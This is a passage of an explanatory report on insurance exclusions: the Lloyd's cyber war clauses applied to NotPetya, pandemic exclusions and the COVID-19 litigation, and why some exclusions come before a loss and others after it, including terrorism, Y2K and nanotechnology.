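| No. 2 (LMA5565) | Attacks during a war, retaliation between named countries, and attacks with a major impact on a state | Attacks as part of a war or immediate preparation for one, and attacks with a major impact on a state | Other attacks, up to a separate lower limit; none if the insurer leaves that limit blank |
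| No. 3 (LMA5566) | Same as No. 2 | Same as No. 2 | Other attacks, up to the full policy limit |
| No. 4 (LMA5567) | Same as No. 3, except that retaliation must have a major impact on at least two named countries | Same as No. 3 | Same as No. 3, plus peacetime attacks with a major impact on a state, for computers outside that state |

The countries named in 2021 were the five in the marine war clause plus Germany and Japan. The 2023 versions dropped the exclusion for retaliation between them, but also made other changes:

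- A "cyber operation" now includes copying data, so espionage can count.
- The state must carry out, direct or control the operation. In 2021 it was enough for someone to act "on behalf of" a state.
- The clauses exclude only "that part of" a loss arising from a cyber operation. The 2021 wording applied to any loss that a cyber operation caused "directly or indirectly", a phrase that now applies only to war.

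The Lloyd's Market Association accidentally included the write-back in Nos. 2 and 3 on January 18, 2023, and removed it twelve days later, according to its *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updates* (2023). An insurer that copied the uncorrected version would have given much wider cover than the association intended.

Insurers and brokers have also written their own versions, which the association checks against the requirements from Lloyd's. Since January 2025, Lloyd's has barred clauses that leave wartime cyberattacks covered outside the warring countries. Its insurers can still sell that cover, but only if the policy grants it clearly and separately.

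### Who decides that a state was responsible

Under *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), the main evidence for attributing a cyberattack was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long, did not attribute the attack or said it could not, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence.

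The clause did not define an unreasonable time. The United States took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya, so under this wording Merck might have waited at least that long for payment on its American computers. A delay that long could damage a smaller company as much as a refusal to pay.

Governments are also imperfect judges of who was behind an attack. Bateman points out that they do not publicly attribute most attacks, often keep their evidence secret and may have political motives. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many outside experts were sceptical, and prosecutors did not publish a detailed case until four years later. Governments may also disagree with each other, which is a problem for a multinational company with computers in several countries.

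The 2023 A forms removed the sequence and the delay in payment. The insurer and policyholder now consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's statement. The insurer still has the burden of proof. This is fairer to policyholders but less predictable, because the clause provides no way to settle disagreements. In its analysis of the Lloyd's requirement, *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"*, the law firm Mallesons expects attribution to cause disputes.

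### What counts as a major impact

Three of the four clauses depend on whether an attack makes a country an "impacted state". A country becomes one if the attack has a "major detrimental impact" on its functioning, by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities, or on its security or defence.

The clauses do not define "major". Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) criticised this gap in the original versions, and the replacements still set no minimum number of people affected, length of disruption or amount of damage. The American terrorism exclusion of 2002, by contrast, had numerical thresholds, which can be arbitrary but give both sides something to measure. If an American court found "major" ambiguous, it would probably interpret the word against the insurer.

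The threshold can also depend on the policyholder's own losses. If a foreign government shut down the computers of a company that runs a national electricity grid, the blackout could make the country an impacted state. The company would then lose its cover because the country depends on it so heavily. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) notes that some clauses from AIG and Zurich avoid this result by not applying the threshold when the attack affects only the policyholder.

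The exclusions are also difficult to apply where borders are disputed. The association did not intend Nos. 2 to 4 to exclude a state's cyberattack on another part of itself, unless the cyberattack is part of an armed conflict or preparation for one. If China launched a cyberattack on Taiwan, a court might therefore have to decide whether the two are separate sovereign states. The association recommends that underwriters take legal advice on such cases.

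### NotPetya under the 2023 clauses

If Merck had a cyber policy with one of the 2023 clauses and its insurer could prove that Russia was responsible for NotPetya, there would be a strong case that Ukraine was an impacted state. Reuters (2018) reported that NotPetya crippled parts of Ukraine's infrastructure, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate that 80 percent of the damage was there. Good Morning America (2020) reported that American victims included the Heritage Valley health system in Pennsylvania, but it would be hard to argue that the attack had a major impact on the functioning of the United States as a whole.

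The likely results, if NotPetya was not part of a war, are:

| Clause | Merck's computers in Ukraine | Merck's computers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nos. 2 and 3 | Excluded | Excluded, because the same attack made Ukraine an impacted state |
| No. 4 | Excluded | Covered by the write-back |

If NotPetya was part of a war, all four clauses exclude the loss wherever it occurred, because the write-back in No. 4 does not apply to wartime attacks. The insurer could cite the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which had begun in 2014, and the White House statement. Merck could reply that malware hidden in accounting software did not support any military operation. The clauses do not specify how closely an attack must be connected to the fighting, so even the most generous one would not settle this part of the Merck dispute.

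### A group with disputed ties to a government

Bateman cites APT41, a hacking group that the security company FireEye linked both to Chinese state espionage and to for-profit attacks that may have been outside the government's control. Suppose a group like this locks an American hospital chain's computers in peacetime, causing a $30 million loss. The chain's cyber policy has a limit of $50 million and, if it uses clause No. 2, a separate limit of $5 million for state attacks.

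If the attack is attributed to a state, the insurer owes nothing under No. 1 and $5 million under No. 2. Otherwise it owes $30 million under either. The insurer would have to prove that the state carried out, directed or controlled this particular attack. Evidence that the group had worked for the state before would help, but neither that nor an official statement that the group was "affiliated" with a government would be enough by itself.

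Under Nos. 3 and 4, the insurer would normally owe $30 million whoever was responsible, because an attack on one hospital chain is unlikely to have a major impact on the United States. Because of this impact threshold, attribution matters mainly in the largest attacks. For example, if criminals acting alone used malware to shut down a country's banks for a month, insurers using No. 4 could owe all their policyholders there, but they could owe nothing if a government had directed the criminals.

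### Criticism of the exclusions

Bateman's main objection to war exclusions also applies to these clauses. Insurers worry about accumulation, where one event causes losses for many policyholders, but the exclusions depend on who caused the loss. Criminals or a faulty software update could disable as many policyholders' systems as a government could. Bateman proposed one exclusion for cyber catastrophes, based on the scale and nature of the losses regardless of cause, and a narrower one for cyber losses connected with physical war.

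Part of the market has moved away from the general "major detrimental impact" threshold. Lloyd's also accepts clauses that instead test whether a state responded with force and whether the attack caused broad damage to infrastructure. AXA XL and the brokers Marsh and WTW have versions that pair a war exclusion with one for infrastructure failures. The force and infrastructure tests should be easier to apply than the general threshold, though an exclusion for infrastructure failures could also remove cover for accidents.

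Lawyers for policyholders have objected that the new clauses remove too much coverage. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) argues that Lloyd's was trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. That is clearly true of clause No. 1, which excludes peacetime attacks of the kind that Merck's property policies covered. The objection is weaker for No. 4. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reports that No. 4 was the most commonly used of the four clauses, and that it excludes state-backed attacks only if they meet certain thresholds.

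The rules bound Lloyd's syndicates but not their competitors, and DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) says that some syndicates considered the rules uncompetitive. Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the exclusion and published a similar clause. In Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*, a defender of the clauses called them "a positive start" and expected them to evolve.

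### Untested wording and AI-run attacks

Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) described the clauses as untested in December 2022, and no court ruling on them appears to have been reported by late 2026. Insurers and policyholders may have settled disputes privately, as Merck and its insurers did.

AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Bateman explains that investigators identify hackers partly by their tools, habits and mistakes. An AI agent that writes new code for each victim may leave fewer of these clues or imitate another group's methods. AI may also let small criminal groups carry out attacks that once required a government's resources, which would make an attack's sophistication weaker evidence that a state was involved.

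It may also be unclear whether a state controlled the attack. If a government releases an AI agent against one country and the agent spreads to others, the insurer can argue that this is still a state's use of a computer system, as with NotPetya. That argument is weaker if the agent chooses a target that nobody in the government wanted to attack, or if a private group runs the agent with only loose official encouragement.

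Insurers are still debating how to treat these attacks. *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) presents the case for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber insurance, based on an interview with the head of cyber at the insurer HSB. None of the four Lloyd's clauses would exclude a peacetime attack by an AI system that no state had used, directed or controlled, however many policyholders it affected.

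## Pandemic exclusions before and after COVID-19

When COVID-19 closed businesses in March 2020, most American commercial property policies already excluded losses from viruses, while many British ones expressly covered some losses from infectious disease. Within weeks, insurers and reinsurers in both markets were adding communicable disease exclusions to property policies, and by June organisers could not buy coronavirus cover for major sports events.

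### SARS and the 2006 virus exclusion

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread through Hong Kong and other parts of Asia in 2003 and kept customers away from many businesses. Some of these businesses claimed on their business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost when a business cannot trade normally. Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012) describes an appeal over such claims nine years after the outbreak. The policy covered infectious disease on the premises and, separately, any notifiable disease within 25 miles. The claimants had no outbreak on their premises, so they relied on the 25-mile clause. Such a clause does not clearly cover losses from the weeks before the authorities make a disease notifiable, which matters when the disease is new.

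In the United States, the drafting body ISO filed a virus exclusion for commercial property policies on July 6, 2006. The form, CP 01 40 07 06, excludes loss "caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" if it can cause "physical distress, illness or disease". The exclusion applies to every part of the policy, including cover for lost income and government-ordered closures.

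*New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) sets out ISO's explanation to regulators, which presented the form as a clarification. ISO said that property policies had "not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease, but that a pandemic might lead policyholders to seek cover that insurers had never meant to give. Its examples included SARS, avian flu and anthrax. ISO also noted that insurers could not depend on the existing pollution exclusion because some courts applied it narrowly.

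Policyholders' lawyers later disputed this account and argued that ISO wrote the exclusion because insurers had already lost money. ISO's memorandum partly supports each side. In it, ISO denied that policies had paid for such losses but conceded that people might disagree about whether contamination is property damage. ISO also tried to prevent one obvious argument by stating in the form that the exclusion's failure to apply does not by itself create cover.

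A second drafting body, the American Association of Insurance Services, wrote a similar exclusion the same year. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that this exclusion also applied to losses "relating to" a virus and to any denial of access to property because of a virus.

State regulators surveyed insurers in 2020 and found that about 83 percent of commercial policies with business interruption cover excluded viruses or disease, though not always in ISO's words. About 98 percent required physical loss. In *Using CCLT data in the fight over immunity legislation*, Baker (2020) reported a preliminary finding by two Yale researchers that most small businesses' liability policies, by contrast, had no virus exclusion. If customers could sue a shop for infecting them, its insurer might therefore have to pay, so laws protecting businesses from such suits could benefit insurers most.

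### Whether a virus damages property

American policyholders sued their insurers over COVID-19 losses, and the University of Pennsylvania's Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker had counted about 2,227 cases by the end of February 2022, according to Claims Journal. Of these, 1,974 involved business interruption and 1,699 cover for orders by civil authorities. Policyholders accused their insurers of bad faith in 768 cases.

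Most of the suits depended on the insuring agreement, which in a typical policy covered lost income only if the business had closed because of "direct physical loss or damage" to property. A kitchen fire clearly meets that test, but a closure order leaves the kitchen unchanged, so the owner had to argue either that the virus had physically altered the premises or that losing the use of them was itself a physical loss.

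A federal court in New York gave an early sign of how judges would respond when it refused a magazine's request to make its insurer pay while the case continued. Hinshaw's *Where We Stand* quotes the court as saying that the virus "damages lungs. It does not damage printing presses."

Hauser (2021), in *State courts not jumping on the federal bandwagon*, explained that by mid-2021 most federal trial courts required a tangible alteration of the property that routine cleaning could not fix. Hauser contrasted a Texas federal court, which largely adopted the reasoning of earlier COVID-19 rulings, with a Pennsylvania state court, which ruled for a gym in a 60-page opinion. The Pennsylvania court relied on older decisions that contamination can count as damage if it makes a building useless or uninhabitable. It let the gym's case continue because the gym had alleged that the virus was actually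 present.

The policyholders' argument was reasonable, because smoke or ammonia can make a building unusable without changing its structure. But cleaning could remove the virus, and infected people could bring it back. Policies also usually based the payment on how long repairs should take, a measure that is hard to apply when nothing needs repair.

SDV, a law firm that represents policyholders, analysed more than 600 trial and appellate decisions up to early 2022 and found that insurers had won over 90 percent. Insurers had won 85 percent even where the policy had no virus exclusion, which suggests that they won mainly because policies required physical loss, and that the 2006 exclusion served mainly as a second defence.

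The exact wording of an exclusion still mattered in some cases. A hotel group in New Hampshire had policies from several insurers. Most of the cover excluded "microorganisms" without mentioning viruses, and a trial judge held that this exclusion did not apply to COVID-19. Another insurer, Axis, won because its exclusion used the word "virus". The state's supreme court later reversed the hotels' victory over the other insurers because it found no physical loss.

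State supreme courts mostly agreed with the federal courts. *The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings of 2022* (2023) lists Massachusetts, Wisconsin, South Carolina, Ohio and Maryland as states whose highest courts refused cover even for losses caused by the virus's presence on the premises. A New Orleans restaurant lost at trial but in June 2022 became the first policyholder to win in a state appellate court. Louisiana's supreme court overturned that decision in 2023.

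A few policyholders did better. Anderson Kill reported that Vermont's supreme court was the first state high court to let a claim of physical loss from COVID-19 proceed, though the court decided only that the policyholder had alleged enough to continue. By October 2024, Law360's *COVID Coverage Questions Linger As Challenges Wind Down* (2024) described the major litigation as largely over. Two months later, the North Carolina Supreme Court decided two cases on the same day, and the outcomes depended on the exclusion. It ruled for a group of restaurants whose policies had no virus exclusion and against a clothing retailer whose policy excluded viral contamination.

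### Why British policyholders did better

Many British policies had extensions that did not require property damage, including the disease clauses in *FCA v Arch* and denial-of-access clauses, which covered closures by the authorities. In *Arch*, the Supreme Court ruled for policyholders on most of the disputed points, partly because it treated each local infection as an equal cause of the national restrictions. It also interpreted several denial-of-access clauses more generously than the trial judges had.

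Policy extensions varied greatly in their terms. One wording in the FCA's *BI insurance test case representative sample of policy wordings* covered loss of access because of government action in an emergency likely to endanger life, but did not cover incidents lasting less than 12 hours or a notifiable disease at the premises. In some cases it would pay at most £25,000. An extension like this could help a dentist's surgery through a short closure, but not replace a large business's income for months.

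By 2022 British insurers had paid more than £1 billion on these claims, according to the regulator's figures. Chambers' *Insurance & Reinsurance 2025* notes that the High Court let insurers deduct government furlough payments, which had reduced businesses' wage costs, from their payouts, and that policyholders appealed.

An English policyholder could also lose, like an American one, because the disease had caused no physical damage. The restaurant Bellini had a disease clause that covered interruption "caused by damage". It argued that the clause would be almost worthless if read literally, because disease does not damage buildings. In 2024 the Court of Appeal read it literally and ruled for the insurer. The contrast between the two countries therefore owes at least as much to what policies covered as to how generous the judges were.

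### Whether the pandemic was one catastrophe

Insurers that owed these claims turned to their reinsurers. Covéa, a French insurer, had covered a large number of British children's nurseries, which were closed from March 20, 2020 until July. Its property catastrophe treaty paid losses above £10 million from any one "Loss Occurrence", defined as all individual losses "arising out of and directly occasioned by one catastrophe". Covéa added its nursery claims together and sought about £69 million, according to *Reinsurer Loses Appeal Over £69M COVID Catastrophe Claim* (Barnard, 2024).

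UnipolSai, an Italian reinsurer, gave two reasons for refusing to pay, according to 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024). It argued that a catastrophe must be sudden and violent and must damage property, whereas the outbreak was a continuing state of affairs. It also relied on the treaty's hours clause, which limited how long one occurrence could last. The limit ranged from 72 to 504 hours for earthquakes, hurricanes and floods, and was 168 hours (seven days) for anything the clause didn't list. On this argument, Covéa could count only the income that nurseries lost in the first seven days.

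Suppose an insurer's nursery claims total £75 million, spread evenly over 15 weeks, so that the nurseries lose £5 million a week. The result depends on what counts as one occurrence:

| What the insurer may add together | Insurer pays | Reinsurers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each nursery's loss separately | £75 million | Nothing, because no single nursery loses £10 million |
| All nurseries, but only losses in the first seven days | £75 million | Nothing, because £5 million is below the £10 million threshold |
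| All nurseries, for the whole closure | £10 million | £65 million, if the treaty's upper limit is high enough |

Arbitrators, the High Court and, on September 30, 2024, the Court of Appeal all found for Covéa. The appeal judges held that the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" could include the outbreak and that nothing in the treaty required a sudden event or physical damage. On the hours clause, they reasoned that a nursery's loss first occurs when the closure affects its premises, just as a loss from fire occurs when the fire does, and that all the income lost afterwards is part of that loss. They added that under UnipolSai's reading, business interruption losses would rarely reach the £10 million threshold.

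English courts can review an arbitration award only for errors of law, and the judges held that the arbitrators were entitled to reach their conclusion. The ruling therefore does not establish that pandemics in general are catastrophes. 4 Pump Court, whose barristers represented UnipolSai, notes that such disputes seldom come to court. The outcome could differ under another treaty that uses the word "event", which implies a particular time and place.

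### The new exclusions of 2020

Reinsurers changed their treaties before these disputes ended. In Law360's *Reinsurers Added Virus Exclusions At April 1 Renewals*, the reinsurance broker Willis Re said that treaties completed well before April 1, 2020 had no COVID-19 exclusion. Several reinsurers tried to impose one on treaties still under negotiation. Some succeeded, while in other cases the insurer signed a letter accepting that its reinsurance did not cover coronavirus losses. In the United States, some reinsurers would provide cover only if COVID-19 or communicable disease exclusions were in place.

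The Lloyd's Market Association supplied standard wording at the same time. It had already published a coronavirus exclusion for personal accident insurance. On March 25, *Communicable Disease Endorsement* (Davison, 2020) introduced LMA5393 for property policies. Five days later, *Communicable Disease Exclusion (Property Treaty Reinsurance)* (Lloyd's Market Association, 2020) announced LMA5394 for the reinsurance of property insurers.

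LMA5393, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Communicable Disease Endorsement* (2020), is much broader than ISO's 2006 form. It excludes losses that arise "directly or indirectly" from a communicable disease, or that occur "concurrently or in any sequence" with one. It also excludes losses from the fear or threat of disease, "whether actual or perceived". The definition includes any disease that passes from one organism to another and can harm people's health or welfare or reduce the value of insured property, so an outbreak among farm animals could qualify.

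If influenza kept a factory's maintenance staff at home and a boiler exploded because nobody had checked it, the insurer would probably have to pay under ISO's wording, because the virus is only a remote cause of the explosion. Under LMA5393, the insurer could argue that the loss is excluded because it arose indirectly from a communicable disease.

Read literally, the clause would even exclude almost any fire, because some communicable disease is always circulating and the fire would occur "concurrently" with it. A court would probably reject that reading, since the endorsement begins by confirming that the policy covers physical loss and damage, but the drafters left courts to decide how far the exclusion reaches.

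The exclusions kept spreading in the next round of treaties. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that communicable disease wording was a key topic in the January 2021 property renewals, even though the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter thought COVID-19 losses looked less disruptive than people had feared earlier in 2020. Insurers were responding to what another pandemic might cost as well as to the claims they had received.

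Some American politicians proposed that insurers pay for COVID-19 losses regardless of their policies' terms. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, opposed these proposals and warned in May 2020 that retroactive cover could threaten insurers' solvency (NAIC 2020).

### Wimbledon

The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament, had bought insurance that explicitly covered pandemics. Its commercial director traced the decision to the outbreaks of foot-and-mouth in Britain in 2001 and SARS in 2003, according to Tennishead's *Pandemic scares helped Wimbledon to balance the books*. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the data company GlobalData estimated the premium at about £1.5 million a year, or £25.5 million over 17 years.

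The club cancelled the 2020 tournament that April. Its turnover for the financial year fell to £3.81 million, from £292 million in 2018/19, but it made an operating profit of £40.5 million. Insider Sport's *AELTC suffers 98% revenue dip despite insurance policy offset* (2021) found in the accounts that the club had received £157 million from its insurance. Another £17 million was due in the next financial year, and a final sum had yet to be agreed. GlobalData had predicted a payout of £114 million, so its estimate of the premium may be inaccurate too.

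If the premium estimate is roughly right, the club paid about 0.9 percent of the eventual payout each year. Ignoring expenses, its insurers could break even only if a cancellation of this size happened no more than once in about 116 years. That price looks low after 2020, but the insurers had some basis for it at the time, because the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 had not stopped the tournament.

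According to ACCA (2020), the club's affirmative cover would have paid nothing if the club had postponed the tournament. The cover was also available only until insurers could reconsider offering it. In June 2020, Edel Ryan of the broker Marsh told ACCA that coronavirus cover for major sporting events was "simply not available in any form".

The club's chief executive, Richard Lewis, found the same for 2021. But in *Wimbledon will not buy pandemic cover for 2021, says CEO* (Sheehan, 2020), he also predicted that the cover would return. When he joined the club in 2012, some insurers were still reluctant because of SARS and swine flu, but they later came back. The loss of cover also affected the LTA, British tennis's governing body, which receives 90 percent of the tournament's surplus. *A challenging year past and a challenging year ahead* attributed some of the uncertainty about the LTA's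 2021 income to the lack of pandemic insurance.

### Why life insurers kept covering pandemics

Life insurers also faced claims from COVID-19 in every region at once. American life insurers' death payments rose by about 15 percent in 2020, to roughly $90 billion, according to their trade association. Yet the insurers did not generally exclude pandemics from new policies.

One reason is that a pandemic can cause a much larger share of policyholders to claim for lost income than for deaths. Lloyd's had pointed out in *Pandemic*, a report on emerging risks, that in many pandemics only a small fraction of those who become ill die. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 life policies that each pay $200,000, and a pandemic kills an extra 2 in every 1,000 policyholders. The insurer owes an additional $40 million. Suppose another insurer covers 100,000 restaurants for up to $200,000 each in lost income,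 and the government closes them all during the same pandemic for long enough to use up the cover. That insurer owes $20 billion, or 500 times as much.

Andrew Pauley, speaking for American mutual property insurers, similarly told members of Congress that insurance was not designed for policyholders who all expect to suffer losses at the same time, and that nobody could say how long those losses would last (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAMIC Tells Congress Pandemic Risk Remains Uninsurable*). His group had an interest in avoiding compulsory cover, but the comparison with life insurance supports its point. A life insurer can use earlier epidemics to estimate extra deaths, but a property insurer would also have to predict which businesses governments would close, and for how long.

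Life insurers also have less freedom than property insurers to stop covering pandemics. Many life policies last for decades at terms the insurer cannot change, whereas property policies usually come up for renewal every year. A life policy that did not pay for death from an infectious disease would be hard to sell. Many life insurers also have a partial hedge, because they pay pensions that end when the pensioner dies. COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who are more likely to be drawing a pension and less likely to have a large life policy.

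None of this would protect life insurers from a pandemic that killed many young adults, as influenza did in 1918. Regulators have asked insurers to prepare for such losses. NAIC's *Pandemics and COVID-19* (2025) describes tougher stress tests for life and health insurers and a capital formula for life insurers that now explicitly includes mortality risk.

### Pandemic cover in 2026

Life and health insurance still pay for illness and death in a pandemic, but ordinary commercial property policies generally exclude the income a business loses. Proposals for public pandemic schemes have not led to replacement cover in the United States or Britain. A business that wants this cover has to look for a separate policy or an endorsement.

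NAIC noted in 2020 that some insurers had offered limited pandemic cover before COVID-19 but few businesses bought it, and that only about 30 to 40 percent of small businesses had any business interruption insurance. By February 2020, ISO had also drafted two optional forms that covered certain coronavirus closure orders. PropertyCasualty360 (2020) reported that the forms excluded cleaning costs and deliberate spread of the virus, and that ISO gave insurers no data for pricing them.

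Munich Re and other specialists have also sold parametric epidemic policies, which pay an agreed sum when a measure such as the number of cases passes a threshold. This avoids the argument over physical damage and lets the insurer fix its maximum loss in advance. The payment, however, may not match what the business loses.

Insurers rarely publish how much of this cover they sell or what they charge for it, so it is hard to tell how far Lewis's prediction has come true. Event organisers need to check whether a policy that covers communicable disease excludes COVID-19 by name, and whether it pays for postponement as well as cancellation.

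## Why some exclusions come before a loss and others after it

American insurers excluded viruses from commercial property policies nearly 14 years before COVID-19, while the London market published its property exclusion in the week Britain locked down. The American exclusion was anticipatory, meaning insurers adopted it before the peril had caused large insured losses. A loss-driven exclusion follows large insured losses or a court ruling against insurers. The timing largely decides whether insurers or policyholders pay for the first disaster, because policyholders bear the losses from a peril that is already excluded.

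### The dates compared

| Peril | First serious warning | First large insured loss | First standard exclusion | Timing of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | 1940s, when insurers discussed atomic damage | 1979, Three Mile Island | 1957 | 22 years before the loss |
| War on land | Air raids of the First World War | Hard to date | 1937, in London | Three years before the Blitz |
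| Year 2000 date problem | By 1997 | None | Filed by December 1997 | Two years before the date itself |
| Pandemic (United States) | 2003, SARS | 2020, COVID-19 | July 2006 | Nearly 14 years before the loss |
| Nanotechnology | By May 2008 | None known | None; one insurance group acted in September 2008 | No loss to compare |
| Terrorism (Britain) | 1970s, IRA bombs in English cities | April 1992 | January 1993 | Nine months after the loss |
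| Terrorism (United States) | 1993, first World Trade Center bombing | September 2001 | January 2002 | Under four months after the loss |
| State-backed cyberattack | 2014, Sony Pictures | June 2017, NotPetya | November 2021 | Over four years after the loss |
| Pandemic (London) | 2003, SARS | March 2020, COVID-19 | March 2020 | Within weeks, before most claims |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as "serious" or "large". War is older than insurance, so it has no obvious first loss. London insurers agreed to stop covering war on land in 1937, after aircraft had bombed Spanish cities but before the Blitz. The 1993 attack on the World Trade Center could count as the first large American terrorism loss, in which case insurers waited more than eight years to respond.

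### Terrorism in Britain

British insurers used to include terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge. The minister Neil Hamilton told Parliament that nobody had needed to think about the cover because the country had never faced significant risks (Hansard, 1993). But the IRA had bombed English cities since the 1970s, and in April 1992 it set off a much more destructive bomb at the Baltic Exchange in the City of London.

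That November, insurers announced that from January 1, 1993 they would exclude terrorism from new and renewed policies for commercial and industrial property. Hamilton explained that they had lost their own reinsurance, which came mostly from large European companies. Claims in mainland Britain were getting worse, and reinsurers were also cutting back worldwide. When reinsurance is scarce, he said, reinsurers typically raise prices and turn away the least attractive business.

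Another large bomb exploded at Bishopsgate in April 1993, almost four months after the withdrawal took effect. Prime Minister John Major told MPs that a government reinsurance scheme had been providing cover since January 1, as the John Major Archive's *PMQT* (1993) records. The bombing therefore tested a scheme that was already in place.

### Terrorism in the United States

American insurers also included terrorism cover at no extra charge. The GAO, the audit agency for which Hillman later testified, explained in October 2001 that insurers' experience had suggested domestic attacks would be few and small. The September 11 attacks were the costliest event in insurance history at the time. An early estimate put the insured losses at $50 billion, but Trout puts them at $32.5 billion in 2001 prices, out of about $80 billion of total damage.

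Insurers promised to pay their share but told the GAO that they did not know what to charge for covering the next attack. Reinsurers began excluding terrorism in January 2002, and primary insurers then did the same, using wording from ISO.

Where cover was still available, it became smaller and much more expensive. Hillman gave the example of a portfolio of New York office buildings insured for $500 million. Its insurer offered $100 million of cover, including terrorism, for twice the previous price, so each dollar of cover cost ten times as much. According to Trout, the cost per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. The lender to a Midwestern shopping mall bought $100 million of terrorism cover and billed the mall's owners $750,000, but the owners obtained a court order temporarily blocking the demand.

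ISO's new wording also excluded events unlike the September attacks. The $25 million threshold did not apply to nuclear, biological or chemical terrorism, which insurers could exclude however small the loss. The war exclusion in general liability policies had previously applied only to liability that a policyholder took on by contract, and ISO greatly widened it. The attacks had prompted insurers to look for other possible disasters, so parts of the new wording were anticipatory, although the exclusion as a whole was loss-driven.

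### The year 2000 problem and nanotechnology

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900, so the systems of thousands of an insurer's policyholders could fail on the same day. The Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance* says that underwriters had some data on even the newest technologies, whereas the date change was a single moment that could not be repeated.

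By December 1997 ISO had filed policy wordings for the Year 2000 problem with state regulators, according to Business Insurance's *ISO giving insurers options for covering Year 2000 risks* (1997). A liability insurer could exclude the problem entirely, exclude only claims from products and completed work, restrict cover to named sites, or leave its policy unchanged. For property, ISO drafted an exclusion and an optional endorsement that covered up to $25,000 of lost income. ISO's *Exclusion* (1997), the form for products and completed work, excluded injury or damage arising "directly or indirectly" from the problem.

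Scott Lange, Microsoft's risk manager, complained that insurers did little for customers if they excluded every problem they could see coming. Insurance agents objected that a company could fix its computers, suffer a loss anyway and have no cover.

Some regulators agreed with the agents. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) told insurers to assess each customer separately and not to exclude those that had shown they were ready. Schulte's *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements* (1999) warned Missouri insurers that blanket exclusions might be unfairly discriminatory. These conditions gave businesses a reason to repair their systems, which a blanket exclusion would not have done.

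The nanotechnology exclusion spread much less widely. On September 24, 2008, the Continental Western group announced that it would exclude injury and damage from nanotubes and nanotechnology "in any form". Carbon nanotubes are extremely thin cylinders of carbon, and Lloyd's had already warned insurers that they could be shaped like asbestos fibres. In *The Implications of Recent Nanomaterials*, Stimers dates a widely reported study of their possible toxicity in animals to May 20, 2008, four months before the announcement.

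Continental Western said it remembered what asbestos had done to the companies involved and did not want to cover risks that were "unknown and unquantifiable". Its exclusion was badly drafted. Technology Law Source's *First commercial insurance exclusion for nanotechnology* (2008) pointed out that the definition of a nanotube would include a hollow carbon-fibre fishing rod. Continental Western also defined nanotechnology as "engineering at a molecular or atomic level", which could describe much of ordinary chemistry.

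### Lost capital and lost reinsurance

One explanation for exclusions that follow a loss is that a disaster uses up the capital insurers need to support their policies. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) summarises the economist Ralph Winter's account of the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. An insurer can credibly promise to pay only what its assets allow, and after a large loss it struggles to raise more capital because investors know less about its business than its managers do. It therefore raises prices and sells less cover.

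Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of capital and collects $2.4 billion a year in premiums. Its premiums are 2.4 times its capital, and American regulators at the time looked more closely at insurers when that ratio exceeded three. A disaster then costs the insurer $300 million, which raises the ratio to about 3.4. To get back to three, it must raise new capital or give up $300 million of premiums. Economists who studied the crisis found that insurers cut back most on business whose future claims were hardest to estimate.

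A shortage of capital after a large loss explains the terrorism exclusions of 2001 well. It does less to explain why the exclusions lasted, since an insurer that withdrew only for lack of capital should return once it has rebuilt its reserves. It also cannot explain the exclusions for nuclear accidents or the year 2000 problem, because no large loss came before them.

A shock usually reaches policyholders through reinsurers. Reinsurers withdrew before primary insurers did in London in 1992 and in the United States in 2001, and they pressed for coronavirus exclusions in the spring of 2020. But they did not lead on the year 2000 problem. Several reinsurance executives told Business Insurance that they would probably cover whatever the primary insurers covered, and one said that a reinsurer would not risk losing a client by excluding more. Primary insurers also acted first in 1957, adopting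 the nuclear exclusion before reinsurers copied it into their treaties.

Competition probably explains the difference. Before a loss, a reinsurer that is alone in excluding a peril will lose business to its rivals. After a very large loss, all reinsurers have claims to pay and want to exclude the same peril, so none gains much by continuing to cover it. Exclusions written before a loss therefore depend more on a body such as ISO or a pool that lets many insurers act together. Continental Western had no such support, which may be why its exclusion did not spread.

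### How an uncertain probability raises the price

Insurers also dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability of a loss. A 1 percent risk is ambiguous if the figure is only a best estimate and experts disagree widely, but not if good records support it. Kunreuther and colleagues tested how much ambiguity affects prices by asking insurance professionals to price hypothetical risks.

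Researchers sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurers and received 171 replies from 43 companies. One scenario concerned an underground tank of toxic chemicals that had a 1 percent chance of leaking and causing $1 million of liability, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions, the experts disagreed about the probability. In others, the loss could be anything from nothing to $2 million, with $1 million still the best estimate.

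The 32 underwriters who priced this tank were told to leave out expenses and profit, but their average answers still implied premiums well above $10,000:

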